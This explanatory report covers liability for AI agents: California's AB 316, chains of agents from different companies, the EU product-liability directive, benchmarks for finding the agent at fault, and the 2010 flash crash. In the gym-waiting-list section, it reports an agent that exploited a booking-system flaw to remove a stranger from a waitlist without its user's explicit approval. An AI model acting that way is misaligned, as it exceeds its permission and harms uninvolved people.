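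A better approach is to ask users less often, and only about risky or unusual purchases. Open mandates already let an agent buy within set limits and return to the user for anything outside them. If Ana's app asked her only about final sales, unfamiliar shops and unusually high prices, it might interrupt her twice a month, and she would have a reason to read the question. The app company would have to decide which purchases were ordinary enough to go through without her. The company would find it hard to blame Ana for a purchase she was never asked about, because it made that decision and could test it on thousands of customers.

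## California's ban on blaming the AI, and harm caused by several companies' agents

A company that can't blame Ana for a bad purchase might try to blame the agent. California barred this defense on 1 January 2026, when AB 316 took effect. The law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm.

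The wording covers the provider, which developed the model; the app company, which probably modified it; and Ana, who used it. So she couldn't blame her agent either if it harmed somebody else. A program as simple as B2C2's may fall outside the law, because the definition of AI requires a system that can "infer" from its input how to produce an output.

### An excuse that rarely worked

The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators, found no case in which blaming the AI had succeeded as a defence. It cited *Moffatt v Air Canada* as an example of an attempt. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral in 2022 when the airline's chatbot advised buying a full-fare ticket and claiming the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required the claim before the flight, so the airline refused to pay. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia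 awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including what the chatbot said. The famous description of the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" was the tribunal's own summary of the airline's argument.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. Legislators made this explicit in September 2025, after the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

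The law also doesn't make a claim easier to prove. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) notes that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their case. For negligence, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

If Ana sues the app company over her laptop, the company's terms of service may matter more than AB 316. The company can't defend itself by saying the agent acted alone, but it can rely on a clause that caps damages at the price of a month's subscription or sends disputes to private arbitration. California courts often enforce limits on liability for ordinary carelessness, but not for fraud or deliberate harm.

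No reported case appears to have applied AB 316 yet. In February, the lawyer Zachary Zaharoff (2026) expected courts to determine the reach of California's many new AI laws, including this one. Elon Musk's company xAI has already brought a federal challenge to another of those laws, AB 2013, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. AB 2013 makes developers publish a summary of their training data.

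### Three companies and a ruined collection

Blaming the AI is only one way to avoid responsibility. When several companies' agents contribute to a loss, each company can blame the others.

Suppose Ben, who lives in California, inherits paintings worth $90,000 and wants to store them. He asks company X's orchestrating agent, which splits a task and passes parts of it to other agents. It chooses company Y's logistics agent, which books a storage unit and calls company Z's agent to set the heating. Ben has never heard of Y or Z. A week at 45°C ruins the paintings. X's agent didn't mention that the goods were oil paintings, Y's agent didn't ask what they were, and Z's agent accepted an absurd temperature.

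Under AB 316, none of the three companies can defend itself by arguing that its own agent acted autonomously. X can blame Y, but it has to show that the company Y, rather than Y's agent, was at fault, because the law refers to the fault of another "person or entity" and software is probably neither. It is less clear whether X "used" Z's agent, because nobody at X knew the agent existed and the law doesn't define "used".

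The companies' best remaining defence is probably that they couldn't have foreseen what their agents would do together. This is very close to the defence that legislators abolished, that the agents acted by themselves, and a judge who accepted the new argument too easily would bring the old one back.

Courts have good reason not to accept this defence easily because, as Blycha and colleagues noted, negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. A company whose agent passes jobs to other companies' agents can foresee that details will get lost. The defence is more convincing if each agent had passed sensible tests and only an unusual combination of agents caused the harm.

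### Do the old legal doctrines still work?

Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog in June 2026, argues that AB 316 and most other liability rules assume a single agent with a known developer. In a chain like Ben's, nobody chose the combination of agents. Srinivasan thinks this makes it harder to apply the law on component parts, employers' liability and joint wrongdoers.

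**Component parts.** A company that assembles a product is liable for the whole product, including faulty parts from suppliers. A supplier whose part was sound usually isn't liable for a defect in the finished product unless it had a substantial role in fitting the part into the design. Srinivasan objects that this assumes a fixed set of parts, whereas X's agent picks its partners during the job. A court would have to decide whether X "assembled" something whose parts it never specified.

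This problem looks manageable because X designed how its agent chooses. A bicycle maker that let a purchasing program switch brake suppliers every week would still be the maker of the bicycle.

Other obstacles are more serious. American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. American product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses, so it might help Ben, whose property was destroyed, but not Ana, who got a poor deal. If each agent was sound on its own and only the combination failed, Ben may have a claim against X alone.

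**Employers' liability.** An employer must usually pay for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. A delivery company, for example, can be liable for a driver's speeding even if it had forbidden speeding. Srinivasan reads this rule too narrowly, as requiring a principal who authorised the specific action, and argues that the authorisation breaks down when one company's agent calls another's.

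The rule fits badly for a different reason. It requires an employee who committed a legal wrong, and software can't commit one. Y and Z are legal persons, but they resemble independent contractors, and a client usually isn't liable for a contractor's carelessness. Ben would do better to argue that X itself was careless because it let its agent hire strangers without checking them.

*Mobley v Workday* shows another way to sue a supplier directly, based on a task its customers delegated to it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected each time. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let his main claims against Workday proceed. The judge reasoned that employers had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday, which could make the company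 their agent under anti-discrimination law. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated, and it depended on the wording of employment statutes, so Ben couldn't simply rely on it.

When several parties' wrongs combine to cause one injury, the victim can sue them all as joint wrongdoers. Srinivasan objects that nobody can tell what each agent contributed without a record of what passed between them at every handoff, and that most systems don't keep one.

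Courts have dealt with missing evidence before. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The victim couldn't prove who had fired it, so California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't. In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The same court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain the injury.

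Courts can also infer fault from the event itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court doesn't need the car's data to conclude that something was wrong, and a storage unit at 45°C seems to be equally strong evidence.

These precedents only partly help Ben. Both hunters had been careless and were in court, but Ben may be unable to show that Z was careless, or even to discover that Z was involved. Californian procedure lets him sue unnamed defendants and demand their names from X, but X can't hand over names it never recorded. As Srinivasan points out, a company may not know which other agents worked on its behalf.

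Srinivasan therefore proposes, among other remedies, a duty to log every handoff and a standard way to identify each agent's developer (see the section on proposals to register, insure or hold accountable the agents themselves). Logs don't automatically show which agent was at fault, as the next section explains.

### Dividing the $90,000

Srinivasan also wants legislators to decide in advance how a loss should be divided, and suggests three rules. Each company could pay in proportion to its fault. The companies could instead be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the whole loss from any of them. Or the law could presume that the orchestrating agent's developer bears the main responsibility unless the developer proves otherwise.

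The choice makes little difference to Ben if all three companies can pay. But suppose a court finds X 50% at fault, Y 30% and Z 20%, and X is insolvent.

| Rule | X pays | Y pays | Z pays | Ben recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its share | $0 | $27,000 | $18,000 | $45,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $0 | $54,000 | $36,000 | $90,000 |
| X alone is responsible | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

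Under joint and several liability, Ben could collect the full $90,000 from Y and leave Y to recover part of it from Z. The table assumes that Y and Z end up dividing X's share in proportion to their own fault.

Proportional liability puts the risk of X's insolvency on Ben, while joint and several liability puts it on the other companies. Y can at least refuse jobs from unknown agents, or insist on proof that their owners have insurance. Joint and several liability is hard on Z, which never dealt with X and pays 40% of the loss despite being only 20% at fault. If Y were insolvent too, Z would owe everything. Plaintiffs would have reason to sue wealthy companies even when those companies had done little wrong.

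Making X primarily responsible is practical because X is the only company Ben knows, and it designed the system that chose the others. But the rule doesn't help him if X has no money. Legislators could presume that X must pay and keep Y and Z liable as a backup.

California's existing rule, in place since a 1986 ballot measure, generally makes defendants at fault jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and destroyed property, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Ben could therefore recover the full $90,000 from Y and Z if he proved his case against them. Many other states have restricted joint liability further, so the same failure could cost him $45,000 elsewhere.

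### The gym waiting list

A small incident in Australia involved a similar mix of parties. A man known only as Andrew told ABC News in August 2026 that he had asked his agent to book gym classes. The agent used OpenClaw, a free open-source program for running agents, and Anthropic's Claude model. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the agent found that the booking system didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it. The agent removed the first person on a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third.

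Andrew told it to undo the change, but it couldn't, because the system did check who was *joining* the list. Nobody appears to have told the person who lost their place.

The story depends largely on Andrew's account. Information Age notes that many readers were sceptical because he works for a company that sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, nevertheless responded with a public warning. ASD (2026) described the removal as something the user "didn't explicitly approve" and advised people to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

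Reports disagree about the order of events, which affects how much Andrew is to blame. The Next Web says the agent removed the stranger before Andrew asked about moving up the list, while Information Age says he asked first. Someone who asks an agent to get him to the front of a queue when there is no legitimate way to do so should expect trouble. Andrew is much harder to blame if the agent removed the stranger unprompted while testing what the system allowed.

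Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, named four parties that might be liable: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the booking system. If this had happened in California, AB 316 would have stopped the first three from blaming the AI. The booking system's operator might still have been able to blame it, since it apparently hadn't developed, modified or used the agent. That would be a weak excuse for such a basic security flaw, but the ban doesn't cover everyone whose carelessness lets an agent cause harm.

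A place on a gym's waiting list is worth too little to justify a lawsuit. Only Andrew did anything to repair the problem, by having the agent report the flaw to the software company.

### What the EU's new product rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, will soon make it easier to claim compensation for some of these harms. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they took every reasonable care. It counts software as a product. According to the preamble to the pre-publication text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

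A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The second factor should help in a case like Ben's, because X would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen its agent working with others.

If Ben lived in the EU, he would also find it easier to prove his case:

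- Once he had shown that his claim was plausible, a court could order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company refused, the court would presume that its product was defective.
- The court would also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use had caused the damage.
- If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, Ben would only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely.

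The companies could try to rebut each presumption. They couldn't use their terms of service to limit what they owed him, and any companies liable for the same damage would be jointly and severally liable.

X, Y and Z would each be liable for defects in their own agents. X would also be liable for a defect in Y's agent if that agent was a component within X's "control", which requires X to have made, authorised or consented to the connection. Under the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands.

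If X keeps a list of approved agents, it has probably authorised the connection. If X's agent can hire anyone on the internet, X might argue that it only made the connection possible, while Ben would reply that X's own software made the connection. The directive doesn't settle this, and it could discourage companies from keeping approved lists, which are a sensible precaution.

The directive's biggest limit is the type of loss it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. Financial loss alone isn't enough, which excludes most of the harms in earlier sections.

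| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Ben's ruined paintings | Yes, if a defective agent caused the damage |
| The same paintings, owned by a commercial gallery | No, because the gallery used them only for business |
| Ana's laptop with half the promised memory | No, because she suffered only a financial loss |
| An agent that overspends its budget | No, for the same reason |
| A bike that a weak agent sells for $38 instead of $65 | No, for the same reason |
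| A lost place on a gym's waiting list | No, because there was no injury or damage to property or data |

People with financial losses must rely on contract, consumer and other national law, and banks may not help them much. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

Companies also keep some defences. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which is harder than proving that the company itself didn't know about it. Finland plans to keep excluding this defence. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in the software.

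Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. About three months before that deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

The national versions won't be identical either. In a separate article for the same firm, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the test for difficulties of proof, which would make the presumption easier to obtain. If a country misses the deadline, someone suing a private company there generally can't rely on the directive itself, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

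The AI Liability Directive, a second EU proposal, might have helped with some financial losses. It would have made it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, for any kind of damage that national law recognised. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while centre-right members argued that the EU already had enough regulation. The withdrawn directive wouldn't have helped the owner of the $38 bike, who would have struggled to identify any fault.

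### Strict liability or negligence?

The EU's product rules are a form of strict liability, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. AB 316 leaves California's existing mixture of rules in place, and in AI cases those rules may often require victims to prove negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, which is difficult while the industry has few settled standards of care.

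Strict liability would be better for Ben if all three companies had taken reasonable care and the paintings were still ruined by a defect that no affordable test would have found. Ben would bear the loss under negligence, but strict liability would shift it to the companies, which can spread the cost over all their customers. Because strict liability doesn't require anyone to be at fault, it works even where there is a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described.

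A negligence rule can be better at preventing harm when several companies are involved. Suppose X could pass the customer's full instructions along at every handoff for $30,000 a year. Without this precaution, a $90,000 loss happens every two years on average, or $45,000 a year. X should take the precaution, because it saves $15,000 a year more than it costs.

If the companies are strictly liable and always divide losses 50:30:20, X pays only $22,500 a year, so it saves money by not spending the $30,000. Under negligence, Y and Z owe nothing if they were careful, so X faces the whole $45,000 and has a good reason to spend the $30,000. But this works only if victims can prove that X was careless, and the difficulty of proving carelessness is the main weakness of negligence.

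Negligence also has an advantage for accountability, because X has to explain what it tested and why it thought that was enough. A strictly liable company can pay Ben without ever discussing its conduct. Many negligence cases settle before anyone gives a full explanation, though.

The best arrangement for a chain of agents probably combines the two. Ben could recover his whole loss from any company whose agent was defective, without proving that anyone was careless. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves by fault, using logs and technical knowledge that Ben doesn't have. The EU directive allows something close to this, since a company that has compensated the victim can pursue the others under national law. But a small company like Z might have to pay $90,000 long before it recovered anything from Y, so it would need insurance before letting its agent take the job.

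## Tests of whether the agent at fault can be found

The three companies in Ben's case can divide his $90,000 loss by fault only if somebody can tell from their logs what went wrong. Researchers test whether this is possible by giving a person or an AI model the full log of a task that several agents failed together, and asking which agent made the mistake and at which step. They call this failure attribution, though it identifies only the software, not the person or company behind it.

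*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical failure. A team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, one agent fetched a table from the web. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but missed *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and counted the film below it as part of the top ten. At step 19, the system answered five, when the correct answer was six. The table was right and step 19 only repeated the count, so the error was in step 16.

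### The first benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent at fault. It contains 184 logs of failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer real-world questions.

A log can contain many mistakes, so the benchmark treats the earliest decisive error as the cause of the failure. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, nearly half an hour per log, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, so each log has one agent labelled as at fault, even where the experts first disagreed.

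OpenAI's GPT-4o then tried to find the same agents and steps at fault. It named the right agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, when it read the whole log at once. It named the exact step most often, in 14.2% of cases, when it read one step at a time. Random guesses would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, accuracy for both fell close to zero.

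GPT-4o did better at finding patterns across failures. When Zhang and colleagues pooled its results for one system, it correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. A deployer with thousands of failures could use such a method to find its weakest supplier, even if many of the individual answers were wrong, but Ben has only one failure to investigate.

### Results in 2026

Newer methods score much higher. Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, maps which earlier steps each step relied on, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. With the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When logs and the exact step in 52.7%.

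Other methods come close. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a filter called DuoTrace to pick out the most unusual steps before a language model reads them. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, work backwards from the final result through handoffs and repeated details, such as numbers, so the model reads less irrelevant text. With CoLFA, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the exact step in 46.2% of the logs, compared with 28.3% without it.

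| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best simple methods, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | CoLFA, 2026 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | DuoTrace, 2026 | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Who&When | DeFA, 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA | CoLFA, 2026 | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The comparison is rough because the conditions differed. On Who&When, for example, CoLFA's model was also given the correct answer to each task. That is often realistic in a dispute. Ana, for instance, knows that her laptop should have 32 gigabytes of memory.

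Stronger models don't remove the difficulty. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 the 126 shorter Who&When logs, and both missed the decisive step about half the time. Errors are much harder to find in long logs. On the LongRCA benchmark, whose 1,140 logs average 156 steps, CoLFA came within five steps of the error in only 36% of logs.

DeFA did much better on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, naming the right agent in 85.4% of cases and the exact step in 80.3%. But the errors in that benchmark were planted, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that planted errors can contain clues that reveal them. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple program found 95 to 100% of the faulty steps by reading each step's reasoning without the rest of the log, so it must have picked up on the wording.

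Models trained on such logs can learn to spot the clues instead of working out which agent was at fault. In one system's logs, the reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on these logs scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. General-purpose models without this training lost at most 9 points. DeFA uses general-purpose models, so its scores may be largely genuine, but anyone using such a tool in a dispute should first test it on failures that occurred naturally.

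The results also depend on how answers are scored. On another benchmark, where several agents can be at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a lenient measure, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted as correct, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

An error rate of one in four is acceptable for an engineer who wants to know where to look first, but it is far too high for deciding which company should pay Ben.

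### Why a complete log may not settle the matter

A mistake may have no visible effect until much later. For example, a bad plan can look sensible until a search based on it fails dozens of steps later. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 220 failures collected from three agent systems. In one of these systems, Magentic-One, an orchestrating agent directs several specialists. A model investigating its logs found only 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of the task, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last.

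Two mistakes may each have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose Y's agent booked a storage unit with a leaking roof, and Z's agent also set the heating to 45°C. Correcting either mistake alone would not have saved Ben's paintings, so neither agent would be at fault under a test that corrects one mistake at a time. The Who&When definition mostly avoids this result because it also adjusts what the agents did after the corrected step, but all the blame then tends to fall on the earlier mistake.

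Each agent may also have acted reasonably on the information it had. Suppose X's agent asked for "climate control at 45", meaning 45% humidity, a normal level for paintings. Y's agent passed the number on. Z's agent, which usually books rooms for drying timber, read it as a temperature and saw nothing odd. No single message is plainly wrong. The failure is that nobody required the agents to state their units, and that omission doesn't appear as a step in any log.

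Researchers also disagree about which mistake should count. Who&When takes the earliest decisive error, while Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and an agent assigned to catch such inventions misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. In Ben's original case, the Who&When rule would probably blame X's agent, which never mentioned that the goods were oil paintings. If Z's agent had the job of rejecting unsafe temperatures, Chen and colleagues' rule would blame Z's agent instead, based on the same log.

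Experts who work independently often disagree too. In a study reported in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts were asked to mark every step that helped cause the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how to do the task. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept their writing code first.

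According to In and colleagues, a failure can have several valid explanations, and models look worse than they are when a benchmark accepts only one. Accepting several explanations makes sense for debugging, because an engineer can fix every step they identify. It is less helpful in a lawsuit, where X, Y and Z could each hire an expert who honestly blames someone else.

### Measuring how much each agent contributed

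Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define contribution more exactly. They usually start with the counterfactual test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

Suppose three agents review a company's payments, and any two approvals release the money. All three approve a $10,000 payment to a fraudster. If any one of them had refused, the other two approvals would still have released the money. By this test, therefore, no agent caused the loss, which can't be right.

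Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a solution in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They gave each party that contributed to an outcome a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the party's act decisive. For A, *k* is 1, because if B had refused, the payment would have depended on A. A therefore bears 1/2, as do B and C. If the company had required all three approvals, any agent could have stopped the payment alone, so *k* would be 0 and each agent would bear 1.

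These numbers add up to 1.5 with the first approval rule and 3 with the stricter one, so they are not shares of the loss. The formula measures the problem of many hands but doesn't solve it, because each agent's score falls when more agents approve a payment than the rule requires. If ten agents approve a payment that needs only two approvals, *k* is 8 and each agent's score is 1/9. A company could lower every agent's score by adding agents that approve everything, although this would make bad payments more likely.

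Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend counterfactual reasoning to events that involve chance. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. Car 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop even if it brakes, and car 2 has a 60% chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. The method compares this with what could have happened:

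| Cars that brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100% |
| Only car 1 | 20% |
| Only car 2 | 60% |
| Both | 12% (0.2 × 0.6) |

If car 2 brakes, car 1's decision not to brake raises the risk from 12% to 60%, an increase of 48 percentage points. If car 2 doesn't brake, car 1's decision raises the risk from 20% to 100%, an increase of 80 points. The average is 64 points, so car 1's degree of responsibility is 0.64. The same calculation for car 2 gives increases of 8 and 40 points, and a degree of 0.24. Car 1 scores higher because its braking would have reduced the risk more. The two scores add up to 0.88 because a 12% risk would have remained even if both cars had braked.

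This way of averaging, called the Shapley value, comes from game theory. In the payment example, it would give A, B and C a third each, whether the company required two approvals or three, which makes it more suitable for dividing a loss. Chockler and Halpern's measure better shows how close each agent was to being able to stop the payment alone.

Both measures depend on what would have happened if the agents had acted differently, which a log doesn't record. Calculating the Shapley value requires knowing the outcome for every combination of agents, which is eight combinations for three agents and 1,024 for ten. Investigators can sometimes rerun the task with one action changed. When Chen and colleagues did this to check their suspicions, accuracy in identifying the exact step rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. A single rerun may not prove much, because the same agent can respond differently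 the next time.

Mu and Najib also assume that, in each imagined alternative, the other parties would have done their best to prevent the harm. This assumption is reasonable for two cars that both want to avoid a crash, but less so for two agents bargaining against each other.

### Does the chain have an end?

Investigators also have to decide how far back to look. Z's agent accepted 45°C, but Z chose the agent, another company built its model, and Y's agent sent the request. Mark Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that there "may be no unique and logical end to a chain of responsibility" in a system of many agents. Different people may own the parts, and the combination of parts changes from one request to the next. There may also be no shared principles from which everyone could reach the same answer.

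Burgess nevertheless offers a rule, which he calls the Downstream Principle. Whoever receives an offer, an instruction or a piece of advice chooses whether to act on it, and is responsible for that choice. Burgess derives this from Promise Theory, a framework he developed for describing how independent parties cooperate, which starts from the idea that nobody can make a promise on behalf of anybody else. Under the rule, a shopping agent is responsible for following its model's advice, the agent's owner is responsible for the agent, and the user is responsible for choosing the service.

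The principle gives receivers a good reason to check what they accept, and Z's agent could have refused to heat the unit to 45°C. But receivers often can't check, as when Ana's agent had no way to look inside the laptop. If applied strictly, the principle would also leave Ben, who is further downstream than any of the companies, with a loss he couldn't have prevented.

Burgess allows for exceptions. Providers remain responsible for serious bugs, and evidence of negligence could shift the blame. He also thinks investigators could determine who was responsible if the parties set out each agent's promises in enough detail. If Z had promised to reject any temperature above 30°C, Ben's case would be much simpler.

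He is probably right that logic alone isn't enough to determine where a chain ends. The disagreements among the experts who read the 289 logs support this. Someone may still be responsible, and a law or contract can still name the party that must pay first.

### Contribution is not fault

Even a perfect measure of contribution would not show that anyone had done something wrong. Suppose the three agents approved the $10,000 payment for different reasons:

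- A compared the invoice with a forged record that no reviewer could have recognised.
- B skipped a check that its instructions required.
- C followed its instructions, which told it to approve anything under $20,000.

Each still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's formula. But A did what it should have done, B didn't, and the problem with C lies with whoever wrote its instructions. Fault is a failure to meet a standard of conduct, so an investigator needs such a standard to tell these cases apart, such as a rule that reviewers must confirm a new supplier's bank details by phone.

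An agent may also be careless without contributing to the loss. If a fourth agent approved the payment without reading it, but only after the money had gone, its degree of responsibility would be zero, though its deployer should still fix the agent.

In Ben's original case, each of the three agents could probably have saved the paintings by acting differently, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. A court that wanted to split the loss 50:30:20 would have to base those shares on something else, mainly how far each company fell short of reasonable care.

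The car example shows a problem with treating contribution as fault. Car 1 gets the higher score because it was better at stopping. If scores like this decided who paid, a company that improved its agent's ability to prevent harm could have to pay a larger share. A standard of conduct would also require asking why car 2 was on a snowy road with a 60% chance of being unable to stop. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

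Chockler and Halpern also defined a degree of blame, which is closer to fault than their degree of responsibility because it depends on what a party believed when it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one of them has a live bullet, but nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame does not account for what a party should have found out.

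The benchmarks don't measure fault either. Chen and colleagues describe failure attribution as a task for developers who want to repair a system, and the best repair may be to a part that wasn't at fault. The cheapest way to protect the next customer's paintings might be to add a temperature limit to Z's software, even if X was the most careless company.

### When rival companies hold the logs

In these experiments, the investigator had one log of the whole task. X, Y and Z would each have a log of only its own part and a reason to make the others look responsible. No published test of failure attribution seems to cover those conditions.

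The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who hid part of each log. With full information, their main method identified the right agent 66% of the time and the exact step 30% of the time. With only the agents' outputs, and not the information they had received or how the system was set up, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. X would be in a similar position if it could read the replies from Y's agent but not the instructions and data behind them. Chen and colleagues also judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures were impossible to attribute reliably from the agents' outputs alone.

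In a real dispute, the missing parts would not be random, since Z could hand over the request for 45°C and withhold a warning that its own agent had ignored. Each company could also choose an AI investigator that favoured its side. In and colleagues found that different models disagreed with one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did. A court could reduce this problem by choosing the model, and the rule for which mistake counts, before anyone sees the results.

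Even the order of events is hard to establish from several separate sources, as Burgess notes. Suppose X's agent sends a correction one second after Y's agent has booked the unit, but X's clock runs two seconds slow. X's log will show that the correction went out before the booking, while Y's log will show that it arrived afterwards. A two-second error that would rarely matter between people could decide a case between agents.

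Reruns also become harder, because all three companies would have to cooperate and still have the same versions of their agents. If Z had replaced its model since the accident, nobody could test what the old one would have done with a clearer request.

Companies can prevent some of these problems by having both sides sign and keep a copy of every handoff, much as AP2 does for payments. The signed copies wouldn't include Z's private instructions or its agent's working notes, which Z may not want competitors to see. A court could appoint a neutral expert to read them and report only what is relevant to the loss.

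## The 2010 flash crash: losses that spread faster than people can act

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about twenty minutes. Exchanges log every order in sequence, and this kind of record would settle many of the arguments between X, Y and Z. Investigators had detailed records of the crash, yet experts still disagree about who or what caused it.

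### Twenty minutes on 6 May

Two American regulators investigated, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Their staff published joint findings on 30 September 2010, which the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page collects. The account begins in Chicago with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day, and many buyers had withdrawn. In New York time, the crash went like this:

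- 2:32 p.m.: A mutual fund company, later named as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.
- 2:41: High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought many of these contracts and began selling them. The steepest fall started.
- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: These traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, but together ended up with only about 200 more than they had before.
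- 2:45:28: The exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
- 2:46 to 2:50: Many individual shares were still falling. Accenture, a consulting company, went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51.
- 3:00: Most shares had recovered much of their loss.

The fund's program was set to sell contracts at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next would be 900. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, the target would rise to 3,600, although no new buyers had arrived. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about twenty minutes. Earlier that year, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the same number, using methods that also took account of price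 and time.

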